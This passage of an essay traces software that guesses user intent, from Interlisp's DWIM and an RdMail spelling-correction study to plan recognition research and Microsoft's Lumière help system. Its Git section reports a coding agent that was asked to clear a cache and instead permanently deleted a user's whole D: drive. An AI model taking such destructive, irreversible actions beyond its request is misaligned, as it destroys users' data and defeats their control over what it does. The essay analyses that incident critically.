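One possible explanation is Interlisp's rule for completing partial names. A user could press the alt-mode key, which the terminal printed as a dollar sign, in place of any number of missing characters, including none. FOO$ therefore matched both FOO1 and FOO. Xerox PARC's *Spelling Correction*, from a later version of the manual, describes a looser form that also allowed for a typing mistake, so that RPETTY$ matched PRETTYPRINT. If the command interpreter had used this rule and treated an ordinary dollar sign as alt-mode, *$ would have matched *. This is only a guess, and the Jargon File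 does not explain how the feature worked.

The story is also a problem for the first step of the no-harm argument. The programmer had made no mistake. "Delete *$" was a valid request, and since there were no backup files, the right response was to delete nothing. DWIM treated the empty result as an error and so created a problem that the programmer would not otherwise have had.

### Conflicting reports about accuracy

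The manual bases its claim that DWIM worked well on "experience with perhaps fifty different users". It reports that DWIM seldom failed to correct an error that a user thought it should have caught, and almost never made a wrong correction. The later manual repeats this judgment but changes fifty users to "a large number". Neither manual gives a count of right and wrong corrections.

Teitelman's 1972 paper includes usage statistics from 11 sessions by eight users at several research sites. Each session combined several sittings at the terminal. For each session, Teitelman reported the number of commands, editing commands, units of saved undo information, spelling corrections and requests to the programmer's assistant, the part of the system that kept the history. Apart from Teitelman, the users did not know that anyone would see the figures, so they had no reason to type more carefully than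 usual.

A second table describes one long session of Teitelman's own in more detail. DWIM compared each misspelled word with only about five candidates on average, although its spelling lists usually held 20 to 50 words. Teitelman credited this to moving frequently misspelled words to the front of the list and skipping words of the wrong length.

These statistics show that DWIM was in regular use and its searches were short. They don't measure how often it was right, because Teitelman counted the corrections without recording which ones users had wanted. The second table also counts changes that the user undid, but this figure covers all changes, not only DWIM's corrections.

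According to the Jargon File, Warren Teitelman wrote DWIM to fix his own typing errors, and it often miscorrected the errors of people who typed differently. Some users said its name stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine".

This complaint is partly fair. DWIM allowed for doubled letters, which had troubled Teitelman on a teletype that stuck. But its setting for fast typists shows that he knew people type differently, and the other errors it checked for, such as a missing or wrong letter, are common among typists in general.

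Joachim Durchholz (2001), a programmer replying to a question about error handling on the comp.compilers newsgroup, was harsher, writing that DWIM had died of "overambition" because it never had enough information to guess the right correction, and that the corrected code was usually worse than the original. Durchholz gave no examples or figures, and described DWIM as trying to correct every type of error, although it responded only to undefined functions and variables without values. Durchholz did not object to simple spelling correction, which was much of what DWIM did, and recalled that compilers for students had used it to rescue programs with a mispunched letter.

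Neither DWIM's developers nor its critics measured how often its corrections were wrong. Both accounts may be biased, since the Interlisp manual's report comes from people who built the system and the critics had reason to remember its failures. The best figures from the period are for a different program.

### An experiment with a mail program

In the early 1980s, Durham, Lamb and Saxe of Carnegie-Mellon University added a spelling corrector to RdMail, an electronic mail program that several hundred researchers used daily. They wanted to know what mistakes people made when typing commands and how many a simple corrector could fix (*Spelling Correction in User Interfaces*, 1982).

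RdMail's commands were short sequences of keywords, such as "headers from Robertson", which listed messages from that person. Users could shorten a keyword as long as only one keyword began with those letters. When RdMail did not recognise a word, the corrector looked for keywords the user could have mistyped by making exactly one mistake: swapping two neighbouring letters, typing one wrong letter, adding one, or leaving one out. The corrector did not score closeness as DWIM did. If several keywords fitted, RdMail listed them all and asked the user to choose.

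The corrector offered no corrections for a single letter, because almost any keyword can be one mistake away from it. At one point the researchers let the corrector consider wrong letters in two-letter words, but users complained that it gave them too many unexpected choices.

During the experiment, RdMail asked users to confirm every correction. To keep users' mail private, the researchers recorded each unrecognised word but not the rest of the command.

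The experiment ran for 41 days and covered 23,361 sessions. RdMail processed 455,811 keywords, of which 2,527, or about one in 180, were unrecognised or ambiguous. The researchers sorted these as follows:

| Outcome or type of error | Share of the 2,527 |
|---|---|
| User accepted a spelling correction | 16% |
| User chose a meaning for an ambiguous abbreviation | 11% |
| Unresolved: one letter | 10.4% |
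| Unresolved: two letters | 9.9% |
| Unresolved: probably some other typing mistake | 2.9% |
| Unresolved: probably the wrong word or a mistake in syntax | 19.8% |
| Unresolved: apparently deliberate | 3.2% |
| Unresolved: user rejected what was probably a good suggestion | 0.4% |
| Unresolved: control characters | 12.9% |
| Unresolved: numbers | 4.6% |
| Unresolved: punctuation | 8.9% |

RdMail resolved 27% of the errors with the user's help. For 13% of the errors, it made a single suggestion, which the user accepted. For another 3%, the user picked from several corrections. The remaining 11% were abbreviations that the user had to clarify, so the program had to list the possibilities but not correct any spelling.

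Durham and colleagues estimated that the corrector had fixed 83% of typing mistakes (353 of 427) in words of three or more letters. This matched earlier research, which had found that the four kinds of mistake the corrector was designed for accounted for over 80% of spelling errors. DWIM looked for the same four kinds, so its rules can't have suited only Teitelman's typing.

Finding possible corrections took about a hundredth of a second on average and 19.2 seconds in total over the 41 days.

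Correcting most of the remaining errors required a different kind of knowledge. Some people correctly spelled "kjob", the operating system's command for logging off, but typed it without first leaving RdMail. Others left out a word that RdMail's grammar required. The researchers also describe a user who tries to file a message under "ICs", for integrated circuits, when the category is called "chips", a match that a program can't find by comparing letters.

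Some errors had simple fixes that did not involve spelling. When users typed D, they nearly always meant Delete, and making it an official abbreviation would have removed 3.7% of all errors. Another 7.2% came from Control-S, which paused the screen. If the screen did not stop at once, people pressed Control-S again, and the second one went to RdMail as if it were part of a command. To fix these errors, the researchers had to know how people used this particular system.

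When RdMail offered one or more spelling corrections, users accepted one only 66% of the time. A version that always picked a correction without asking would have done something the user had not agreed to in at least a third of these cases. Some refusals were probably accidents, since pressing carriage return meant no in the researchers' examples. Some users were also only playing with the corrector, including one who typed 28 misspellings of "Put" in a row. Durham and colleagues could not tell how many of the rejected suggestions had been right.

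The 66% figure suggests that the claim "almost never" needs counts to support it. The figure is not an estimate of DWIM's accuracy, because DWIM had a cutoff, did not choose between equally good matches, and gave priority to names the user had recently worked with.

### Choosing a safe default

Durham and colleagues illustrated the danger of a wrong correction with an invented example. A user types "overwite", and RdMail finds one possible correction, Overwrite, which permanently removes messages that the user has marked as deleted. The user meant "dover wite", a command to print a file named WITE on a Dover printer, but left out the first letter and the space. RdMail looks only for corrections that involve a single mistake, so it doesn't find the intended command.

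If RdMail carries out its only match without asking, the user loses the messages. A confirmation prompt may not help if the default answer is yes. RdMail's users often pressed carriage return to accept a default, such as the usual printer, and someone with that habit could approve the deletion without reading the question. If the default is "no", the same habit leaves the messages intact, and the user can retype the command.

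Asking for approval is a safe default before correcting "overwite" to Overwrite, but it would be a nuisance before correcting "hlep" to Help. The second correction is almost certainly right, and a mistake would only display some unwanted text. Even when the two corrections are equally likely to be right, they can call for different treatment because an overwrite can't be reversed. In 1999 Horvitz expressed this kind of trade-off as a threshold probability, the level of confidence above which acting is better than holding back.

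Durham and colleagues suggested assuming that a correction is right if its effects can be undone, and asking the user if they can't. RdMail did a simple version of this. It corrected its main commands automatically, because the dangerous ones required confirmation even when spelled correctly. It asked before correcting the name of another program to run, since running the wrong one might delete files.

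By this standard, DWIM's rule about silence was risky. If the user didn't respond, DWIM used a default based only on the type of repair. The default was yes for an ordinary misspelling, so a correction could be approved without a keypress whether the corrected function would add two numbers or erase something.

Confirmation also had a weakness. Some of the researchers' own users found the warnings tiresome and repeatedly asked for a way to turn them off, and RdMail's maintainers provided one. The corrector could then turn those users' typing mistakes into valid but irreversible commands without warning.

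The corrector soon spread beyond RdMail. The researchers put it in a shared library at Carnegie-Mellon, and programs that used the library gained spelling correction the next time someone rebuilt them, without any work by their authors. But an author who did not know about the corrector would have had no reason to mark which commands were dangerous. Clark (1985), in *A Possible Alternative to Min-Matching for System Define Keywords and Aliases*, proposed the published article as a model for telescope commands at the National Radio Astronomy Observatory.

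### Git and coding agents

Git, which most software developers now use to track changes to their code, has a similar corrector. If someone types "git brnch", Git suggests "branch" but by default does not run it. The help.autocorrect setting can make Git ask for confirmation, run the corrected command immediately, or run it after a delay. As with DWIM, doing nothing during the delay counts as approval.

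Git's autocorrection delay is set in tenths of a second, but many users set it to 1 thinking that this switched the feature on. Git then displayed a message that it would continue in 0.1 seconds, which is too short for anyone to read it and react. In 2025 Git's developers changed the meaning of 1 to "run immediately", which is what it already did in practice.

AI coding agents interpret requests written in ordinary language and can run almost any command on a user's computer, so a wrong guess can do far more damage. In late 2025, a user of Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported asking it to clear a project's cache, a folder of temporary files. The agent ran a Windows command that deletes folders without moving them to the Recycle Bin, and ran it on the whole D: drive instead of the project's folder. The user posted screenshots and a video, and said recovery software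 had failed to restore photographs and other files. Google said it was investigating.

The user had turned on a setting that let the agent run commands without approval, much like DWIM's TRUSTING mode. But DWIM's corrections were small edits that Interlisp could always undo, while the agent's command was irreversible. As in the "delete *$" story, the user had not made an error. An agent that followed RdMail's approach would have asked before deleting anything permanently, even with approvals turned off for everything else.

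## Recognising a user's plan from requests and actions

A program that infers goals looks for something the user may never have expressed, unlike DWIM and RdMail's corrector, which looked for a word the user had tried to type. When a traveller asks a station clerk what time the next train to Montreal leaves, the question contains no error, but a good clerk will often also say where to find the train. To know that this would be useful, the clerk has to guess why the traveller is asking.

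From the late 1970s, researchers tried to build programs that could infer a user's goal from some of the steps taken towards it. They called this plan recognition. It reverses planning, which starts with a goal and works out the steps. Most recognisers relied on a plan library, a fixed set of goals and the steps that serve them. The program looked up which goals an observed action could serve, and could then predict the remaining steps.

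### The clerk at the railway station

*Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (Perrault, Allen and Cohen, 1978) considers a clerk who answers the question about the Montreal train with "At 6:15 at Gate 7". The paper treats asking and telling as actions, which, like opening a door, have effects and preconditions (things that must be true before the action can work). A passenger can't board a train without knowing both when and where it leaves. The clerk infers that the passenger wants to board, looks for preconditions the passenger probably can't meet without help, which the paper calls obstacles, and supplies the missing information.

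James Allen wrote a program that played the clerk. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, trace the reasoning that leads from "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" to the answer "Yes, at 3:15":

1. Taken literally, the passenger wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
2. People who ask whether something is true often want it to be true, so the passenger probably wants the clerk to know the time.
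3. The clerk must know the time in order to tell it to anyone, so the passenger probably wants to be told.
4. Being told the time results in knowing it, so the passenger probably wants to know the time.

None of these steps is certain. Someone who asks whether a train is late may be hoping it isn't. The program therefore rated the possible interpretations, and marked down any in which a person acted to bring about something they believed was already true. This rule explains why "Can you pass the salt?" is normally a request. The speaker already knows the other person can pass it, so the literal question would be pointless.

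Rules like these can produce many chains of reasoning, so the program needed a way to choose between them. It gave priority to chains that led to one of two expected goals, boarding a departing train or meeting an arriving one. Suppose a passenger says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?" The station is in Toronto, so a train to Windsor must be departing, and the passenger must want to board it. The passenger evidently knows the time but perhaps not the place, so the clerk replies "Gate 8". The program could produce this answer without reconstructing the full sentence the passenger had in mind.

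If a question fitted both goals, the clerk asked for clarification. "When is the Windsor train?" could come from someone travelling to Windsor or someone meeting a train from there. In Perrault and colleagues' example, the clerk replies "The train to Windsor?" and gives the time after the passenger says yes.

Much of the clerk's success came from having only two goals to choose between, boarding a train and meeting one, so one fact about destinations was enough to determine which the passenger wanted. At a real station, someone who mentions the 3:15 to Windsor might be comparing it with the bus and want to know the fare rather than the gate, while someone else might have left an umbrella on it. The program could interpret their requests only as plans to board or meet the train, so it would direct both of them to Gate 8.

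In *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980), Perrault and Allen describe the station as a real setting, but one limited enough to keep conversations short and the goals few. They report that the program could handle all the examples in their paper. They had chosen those examples to illustrate a theory of language, so the result does not show how well the program would have handled real passengers.

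The clerk example shows one way to get from a goal to a need. Once the program has worked out the person's plan, it can look for the step where they will get stuck. Mistakes at this stage did little harm, because a regular traveller who already knows the gate loses only a second hearing it again.

### Being understood and being watched

The clerk also had the advantage that passengers wanted to be understood. Perrault and Allen illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. You might get rid of a greedy visitor by throwing a coin out of the window for them to chase, without telling them anything, but asking them to leave works only if they recognise what you want.

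People word their requests so that the listener can work out what they want, and the listener can assume that the speaker intended the obvious inferences. The speaker's intention affects what counts as a proper answer. If a passenger asks "Do you know when the train leaves?" only to find out whether the clerk knows, "No" is a complete reply. If the passenger is asking for the time, a clerk who can't give it should offer some explanation.

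Keyhole recognition means inferring a person's goal by watching them when they are not trying to communicate it. Someone opening menus in a spreadsheet, for example, is trying to get work done, not to show an observer what the goal is. The experts in Lumière's Wizard of Oz study had to work this way, guessing what spreadsheet users wanted by watching their screens. DWIM's position was closer to that of a clerk answering a question, since an Interlisp user who typed a command was addressing the system and trying to follow its rules.

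### The fewest plans that fit

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen proposed a general method for keyhole recognition. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, explains it with a library of four plans:

| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Go hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunt | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Rob a bank | Get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cash a cheque | Go to a bank |

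Suppose the program is given the input that someone has got a gun. Logic alone implies nothing about the person's plan, because the rule in the library is that hunters get guns, not that people who get guns are hunters. Kautz therefore also assumed that the library is complete, so that every action is a step in one of the listed plans. It then follows that the person is either hunting or robbing a bank.

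Now the person goes to a bank. Robbery would explain both actions, but so would a hunting trip combined with a visit to cash a cheque. Kautz's second assumption is that people are carrying out as few separate plans as possible:

choose the smallest set of plans such that every observed action is a step in at least one of them

The program infers that the person is robbing the bank because that explanation needs only one plan, whereas hunting and cashing a cheque are two. If information from another source rules out robbery, the program infers that the person is hunting and cashing a cheque.

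When several smallest sets remain, the program accepts only what they have in common. In a cooking example, someone makes marinara sauce, which could be for spaghetti or chicken, so the program concludes only that the person is preparing a meal. When the same person makes noodles, the program rules out chicken, leaving spaghetti marinara. A help system could use the first, vaguer conclusion to offer general advice and wait for more evidence before offering a recipe.

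The method can require a lot of computation, because people do more than one thing at a time and the program must consider which actions belong together. Kautz calculated that the number of possible groupings of n actions could grow as 2ⁿ, which is about a million for 20 actions. A rule that needs less computation is to assume that each new action continues the plan the person was most recently working on, if it fits. According to Kautz, all earlier recognisers had used some version of this rule. Interlisp similarly filled in a missing name with the last one the user had mentioned.

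Deciding where an explanation should stop is also hard. Kautz's program stopped at plans that were not steps in any larger plan, but Kautz doubted that such plans could always be listed and suggested that "stay alive" might be the only one. A spreadsheet user may be widening a column to make a table fit, to finish a report and to keep a job, and a help system has to pick the level where it can help.

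### Mistaken and missing plans

Kautz's method assumes that the designer has listed every plan in a library and that users carry out their plans correctly. Suppose someone takes a gun to be repaired and stops at the bank to deposit money. If the library contains neither errand but includes both actions as steps in a bank robbery, the program will report a robbery. It cannot conclude that the person is doing something the designer did not list.

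When an action fits nothing in the library, the program at least has a sign that something is wrong. *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990), a thesis on this problem, states that systems with pre-stored plans "simply fail" when faced with a novel plan. It proposes supplying new planning information when the program needs it. That helps only after someone has noticed the gap, and in the bank example the gap is hidden because the program finds a good match.

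Kautz accepted the limits of a fixed plan library, which he considered suitable for stereotypical behaviour. A program could instead build new plans by linking the effects of one action to the preconditions of another, as Allen's clerk did, but it could build infinitely many. Kautz thought that understanding a new plan might be better treated as a form of learning.

People also make mistakes and change their minds halfway through. Kautz suggested handling simple errors by adding a plan called Error for every action, with that action as its only step. The program could then classify a stray action as a mistake, but this is little help unless it can also infer what the person was trying to do.

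A system can misread a user's plan when the user holds a false belief. Suppose a passenger at the Toronto station wants to go to Montreal, wrongly believes that the Windsor train stops there, and asks which gate it leaves from. A clerk who assumes that the passenger knows the route will infer a trip to Windsor and give the correct gate number, sending the passenger the wrong way. Martha Pollack's *A Model Of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between The Beliefs of Actors* (1986) argues that existing systems were prone to this failure because they assumed that the user and the program had identical beliefs about actions. Pollack's model dropped that assumption, so a program could represent a plan that the user believed would work but that was unworkable according to the program's own information.

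### From the fewest plans to the most probable

The bank example also shows that counting plans is a flawed way to choose an explanation, because it ignores how common each plan is. Suppose that on an autumn day in a country town, one adult in 50 goes hunting, one in 20 cashes a cheque, and one in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, one adult in 1,000 does both. Robbers and hunters who cash cheques all get a gun and go to a bank, so those actions don't favour either explanation. The person is still 1,000 times more likely to be a hunter cashing a cheque than a robber. Kautz's rule picks robbery because it prefers the explanation with fewer plans.

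Kautz acknowledged that probabilities could represent that some plans are more common than others, while his own theory could not. He wrote that in some settings it is not enough to list every plan that might explain the evidence, and the program must identify the most likely one.

Charniak and Goldman took this approach in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991) and developed it further in a 1993 article. Their program held general facts about the world and rules for turning the relevant ones into a Bayesian network, which it then used to find the most probable plans. Kautz had raised the difficulty that a designer can't draw a network in advance with a place for every possible plan, because a language that can describe any person buying any object in any shop can describe infinitely many plans. The program addressed this by building a network to suit the observations.

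Someone has to supply the probabilities, either by estimating them or by collecting data on what people do. Probabilities also don't solve the problem of missing plans. As Kautz pointed out, a Bayesian analysis normally assumes that its list of hypotheses covers every possibility. If the gun repair is not on the list, its probability goes to the other explanations, and the program may assign a very high probability to a wrong one.

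### The UNIX Consultant

At the University of California, Berkeley, Robert Wilensky's group tried to build a program that could do the work of a person who advises computer users. People controlled the UNIX operating system by typing short commands, such as rm to delete a file and mv to rename one. Beginners often knew what they wanted to do but not the name of the command. Wilensky's progress report on the project, *UNIX Consultant*, describes a program meant to explain terms, give the names and formats of commands, suggest plans, fill in the details of a user's own plan and help when a command went wrong.

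The UNIX Consultant (UC) took questions in ordinary English. Like the clerk, it had a user who wanted to be understood, but it had to consider far more than two possible goals. In *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project*, Wilensky, Chin and colleagues (1988) write that they chose the subject partly because an operating system is large and complex. They hoped that working on it would force them to tackle basic problems in language, planning and knowledge representation.

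UC could correct some of a user's false beliefs. If a user asked whether rn was the command for renaming files, UC could explain that rn was for reading news and that mv renamed files. To do so, it needed an entry for what each command did and another for the user's goal.

The researchers had to write this knowledge by hand, including the commands, their formats, the goals they served, and the English words and constructions that people might use to ask about them. David Chin's part of the system modelled the user. It sorted people into four levels, from novice to expert, and commands by difficulty, so that UC could estimate which commands a person already knew. A question about a simple command suggested that the user was a beginner and would need a fuller answer.

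To answer users' questions, a program needed facts about what people want as well as facts about UNIX. Suppose a beginner asks how to free some disk space. Deleting every file would work, and a program with information only about what commands do couldn't rule that answer out. Someone must also add the fact that people generally want to keep their files, which no beginner would think to mention and a UNIX manual is unlikely to include.

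### Two novices and a photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, studied what happened when people did not follow the plans stored in a program. The resulting report, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), became one of the best-known criticisms of plan recognition. Suchman videotaped pairs of people using a large photocopier for the first time, with only an experimental help system to guide them. Working in pairs gave them a reason to talk, so the tapes recorded what they thought they were doing without anyone having to ask.

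Users of the help system first answered questions about the copying job, such as whether the original was bound and whether the copies should be two-sided. The system treated the answers as a statement of the users' goal and selected a matching procedure. It then displayed the instructions in order, moving to the next when the copier detected that the users had carried out a step.

The copier could detect changes to its own state, such as a button press or the opening of a cover. It couldn't detect users reading an instruction aloud, disagreeing about what it meant, or pointing to the wrong part of the machine. Suchman's transcripts listed the user actions that the copier could detect in one column and those it couldn't in another. Other columns recorded what the copier displayed and the designers' reasons for displaying it. Comparing the columns showed where users were getting into difficulty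 while the copier detected nothing unusual.

Kautz later noted a related gap in his own work, which was that his program received actions someone had already described, such as "making marinara sauce". He thought this was reasonable for commands typed at a terminal. The photocopier's only evidence of what two people were doing was the movement of a cover.

Some of the worst trouble arose when users took an action that was wrong in the procedure they thought they were following but correct in a different one. Suchman called this a garden path. The machine detected no error and displayed the next instruction for the other procedure, which the users took as confirmation that they had acted correctly. Suppose two people are copying a book page by page. They lift the cover to check that page 3 is straight, then close it. If the system treats a closed cover as a sign that the next page is in place,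 it will tell them to press Start, which would be the right instruction if they had changed the page. They press it and get a second copy of page 3.

Repeated instructions also confused users. When a person repeats an instruction, it usually means the listener got it wrong. On the copier, the same instruction could reappear because users had to do the same thing with the next page, because their last attempt had failed, or because they had unknowingly sent the machine back to an earlier stage, and they had to guess which.

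A human helper in the room would have heard the puzzled conversation and stepped in. Suchman's close reading of a few sessions shows how such breakdowns happened, but not how often. More plans in the library would not have prevented the mix-up over page 3, since the library could have included both checking and copying, and the cover would have moved the same way for either.

The preface to Suchman's report recounts Thomas Gladwin's comparison of European navigators with those of Truk, a group of islands in the Pacific. The European navigator plots a course and relates every move to it, and when something unexpected happens, changes the plan before changing direction. The Trukese navigator starts with an objective and responds to the wind, waves, currents and stars along the way. Suchman argued that all purposeful action is more like Trukese navigation than plan-based programs assumed. People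 use plans to prepare for action and to explain it afterwards, but what they do at each moment depends on the circumstances. A program that treats the plan as the cause of each action will therefore misread people whenever they adapt to something it can't detect.

Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon replied in 1993, in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation*. Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, had long argued that thinking consists of processing symbols. Vera and Simon agreed that people respond to their surroundings, but denied that this put their behaviour beyond symbolic models, since a program can take in new information after every step and revise or drop its plan. Supporters of situated action had put forward programs as alternatives, such as Pengi, which played a video game without planning ahead. Vera and Simon argued that Pengi still used symbols, because it had internal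 states that stood for things in the game.

Vera and Simon had a good case against the claim that no symbolic program could adapt its actions to circumstances as they arose. Their broad definition of a symbol made that case easier to defend, since it could include any internal pattern that stood for something in the world, and almost all programs have such patterns. Suchman's photocopier evidence is compatible with their reply, because even a program that revised its plan after every step would have needed some way to find out that the users had lifted the cover only to look.

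## How Lumière estimated what a user needed

Early in the Lumière project, Horvitz and colleagues tested whether people could estimate a user's needs, as they wanted a program to do. Working with psychologists from Microsoft's usability laboratory, they ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer system. They gave spreadsheet tasks to people with varying skill in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and sometimes offer advice on a second monitor. The advice actually came from Excel experts in a separate, soundproofed room, who could see each user's screen, mouse movements and typing but did not know the tasks. Users and experts thought aloud while the researchers videotaped them.

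The researchers reasoned that if experts struggled to guess what users wanted, a program would struggle too. They also hoped to learn which clues the experts used to judge whether someone needed help and with what.

The experts could identify users' goals and needs by watching them, but they found it hard. They were usually unsure what the user was trying to do and whether a particular piece of advice would be worth giving. Sometimes they were confused for a while before the goal suddenly became clear.

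Although users had heard that the system was experimental, they read its advice carefully and often took it seriously. When an expert described a feature that had nothing to do with the task, users often got distracted and started experimenting with it. The expert then saw them using the feature, concluded that the guess had been right, and gave more advice of the same kind.

Suppose a user wants to line up a column of figures, but the expert wrongly guesses that they want a chart and explains how to make one. The user opens the chart menu to see whether it might help. To the expert, this looks like the behaviour of someone who had wanted a chart all along. A program could misread the visit in the same way. After it has suggested charts, a visit to the chart menu is weak evidence of what the user originally wanted, because the suggestion may have made them curious.

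With practice, the experts learned to offer advice less readily, to break it into small steps, and to word it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). A user can quickly dismiss a conditional suggestion that doesn't apply. Horvitz and colleagues did not report how many people took part or how often the experts guessed correctly, so the study shows what kinds of mistakes to expect but not how common they are.

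### Clues to what a user needs

The researchers identified six classes of evidence from the study:

| Evidence | Examples |
|---|---|
| Search | Exploring several menus, scrolling through text, clicking on parts of the screen that do nothing |
| Focus of attention | Selecting a chart or other object, or lingering on one part of a document |
| Introspection | Pausing suddenly after a burst of activity, or slowing down |
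| Undesired effects | Undoing a command, or closing a dialog box soon after opening it without using it |
| Inefficient commands | Taking a long route to something that has a shortcut |
| Document content | Special features of a document's structure or meaning, and what the user does with them |

Some of these clues, such as a pause, suggest that a user wants help but don't indicate the subject. Others, such as selecting a chart, indicate the subject but are just as common among people who don't need help. Someone who selects a chart and then pauses provides both kinds of evidence.

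Horvitz and colleagues made little use of document content in their first systems. They avoided detailed modelling of "deeper commonsense knowledge" about what documents contained and what the software's functions were for, and concentrated on the other five classes. Lumière could therefore detect that a spreadsheet contained a chart, but not that it was a household budget. The experts in the study, by contrast, could read the column headings on the user's screen and draw on what they knew about budgets.

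### From clicks to modeled events

Unlike Kautz's plan recogniser, Lumière had to produce its own descriptions of actions from clicks and keystrokes, which the ordinary version of Excel did not report. The Excel developers helped create a special version that reported some mouse and keyboard actions, which menus and dialog boxes the user opened and closed, and which cells, rows, columns or charts the user selected. It also reported on the file's contents, such as whether they included a chart. This version still lacked some of the information the researchers wanted, so they had to redefine their evidence to fit what they could get.

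A single report that a menu has opened means very little. Lumière combined these raw reports, which the researchers called atomic events, into modeled events: meaningful patterns with names like "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". The researchers created a small programming language for defining the patterns. Three of its operators were:

- **Dwell(t):** the user does nothing for at least t seconds.
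- **Seq(x₁, ..., xₙ, t):** the listed events happen in that order within time t.
- **TightSeq(x₁, ..., xₙ, t):** the same, with no other events in between.

The difference between Seq and TightSeq matters for a clue like undoing a command. Suppose a user changes a chart's colours, types a number into a cell, and presses Undo. Seq would match the colour change followed by the Undo, although the user was only taking back the number. TightSeq would not, because typing the number came in between.

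A patent on the system by Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, *Intelligent user assistance facility*, gives this definition of a modeled event called Dwell_on_Chart:

`and(Select_Chart, Dwell(5,s))`

One modeled event occurred when the user selected a chart and then did nothing for five seconds. Designers could use such an event in defining another. They could also group actions with the same effect, so that saving a file counted as one event whether the user clicked an icon or used the keyboard.

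Five seconds is a longer pause for a fast worker than for a slow one, so the language offered "scaled" seconds, which Lumière lengthened or shortened according to how fast the user normally issued commands. Every pattern still needed an exact cutoff, so under a five-second rule, a pause of 4.9 seconds did not count.

### The network

Lumière used the modeled events as evidence in a Bayesian network. The Excel version covered about 40 problems that users might have, spread across much of the program.

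The network worked like medical diagnosis, which researchers had already used such models for. A doctor knows that a disease makes certain symptoms more likely, and reasons backwards from the symptoms to the disease. In Lumière's network, a need for help with charts made certain behaviour more likely, such as selecting a chart and then pausing. When Lumière detected that behaviour, it gave that need a higher probability. The user's competence and the state of the document affected how likely each need was to begin with. Experts estimated the probabilities by hand, and when the researchers published their paper, they were still working on ways to learn them from usage records.

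Lumière used the evidence to calculate the probability of each need and the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. It used the second probability to decide whether to interrupt.

As with a plan library, Lumière could not recognise a problem that was missing from its list.

### An example: the telephone

An example with invented numbers shows how a network can allow for pauses that have nothing to do with wanting help.

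Suppose one user in ten wants help at a given moment, so the odds are 1 to 9. A search through the menus is five times as likely from a user who wants help as from one who doesn't, and a pause is three times as likely. Assume again that searching and pausing are independent within each of these two groups. If the program detects both a search and a pause, then:

odds that the user wants help = 1/9 × 5 × 3 = 15/9

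This is a probability of 15/24, or 0.625.

Now suppose the user stopped because the phone rang. People stop to answer the phone whether or not they want help with a spreadsheet, so the pause is no longer evidence that the user wants help. The menu search is the only evidence left, and the odds fall to 5/9, a probability of about 0.36. Learning of one cause for an event makes the other possible causes less likely, an effect statisticians call "explaining away."

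The program cannot detect a phone call, so it can only allow for calls in general. Suppose that 60% of users who want help pause, compared with 20% of other users, which gives the ratio of three. Suppose also that one user in ten in each group gets a phone call and always pauses to take it. Leaving out those users, 50 of the remaining 90 who want help pause, compared with 10 of the remaining 90 who don't want help. Without a call, then, a pause is five times as likely from a user who wants help.

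| Information about the phone | The pause multiplies the odds by | Probability that the user wants help |
|---|---|---|
| The user is on the phone | 1 | 36% |
| None | 3 | 62.5% |
| The user is not on the phone | 5 | 74% |

The program's answer of 62.5% is correct on average, but too high for users on the phone and too low for everyone else. With these numbers, phone calls would account for 29% of the cases in which the program detected both clues. The program couldn't identify those cases by calculating more accurately from the same clues, but a microphone might help. Horvitz and colleagues considered sounds and video as possible evidence and were also looking into tracking users' gaze, but the Excel prototype relied on the mouse, the keyboard and the state of the file.

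### Letting old evidence fade

A user's search through the menus ten minutes ago is weak evidence of what they want now. A thorough model would include the user's goal at each moment and how each goal depends on the previous one, but this makes the calculation much more complex. Lumière instead considered only the current goal and gave each piece of evidence less weight as it aged.

Experts gave selected events a horizon, the period during which the evidence kept its full strength, and a rate at which it faded afterwards. The fading could be linear or exponential. For exponential fading, they specified a "likelihood half-life", measured in user actions since the event instead of minutes, so the evidence didn't fade while the user was idle.

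As evidence aged, Lumière moved its probabilities towards the values for the event not having happened. To continue the invented example, suppose that 50% of users who want help search the menus, compared with 10% of others. A fresh search multiplies the odds that a user wants help by 5. The probabilities of *not* searching are 50% and 90%. After one half-life, each figure has moved halfway towards these values, so the first stays at 50% and the second rises from 10% to 50%. The search then no longer affects the odds. If the user pauses at this point, the odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, compared with 62.5% when both clues were fresh.

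After several more half-lives, the search counts slightly against the user wanting help, because people who have not searched the menus are a little less likely to want help than people in general. It then multiplies the odds by about 0.56 (50 ÷ 90).

In one example in the patent, the program checks every ten seconds whether a novice needs help with charts. The user selects a chart and pauses, then opens a chart dialog box and cancels it. The successive probabilities that the user needs help are 2%, 7%, 4%, 13% and 4%. These figures show how the estimate was meant to rise with new evidence and fall as that evidence aged, but they do not follow from the likelihoods printed with them.

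### A record of competence

Lumière assessed a user's skill in two ways. Users could choose their level from a menu, and the program kept a lasting record in the Windows registry of important tasks they had completed and help topics they had read. Experts could also add variables to the network for skill in a particular area, such as making charts, based on how often the user had successfully used the related features.

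In the patent, Horvitz and colleagues give an example in which only the user's level of expertise changes. The user adjusts the layout of text and the appearance of rows and columns, pausing along the way, and then asks for help. For an expert, the program's best guesses are help with fonts, advanced formatting and changing the dimensions of the spreadsheet. For a novice who has done the same things, it suggests basic work with rows and columns, alignment and simple chart formatting.

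The best response also depended on what help the user had already received. In another example in the patent, a beginner who has never closed a program without help spends almost ten minutes in an email program, clicks on several unrelated icons, sends a message and then stops. The network selects a tip on how to exit as the best response. If the user received help with exiting in the last two minutes, however, the best response is to do nothing.

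A record of completed tasks is an imperfect measure of skill. If a colleague makes a chart on someone's computer, the program will record that the user can make charts.

### Interpreting typed questions

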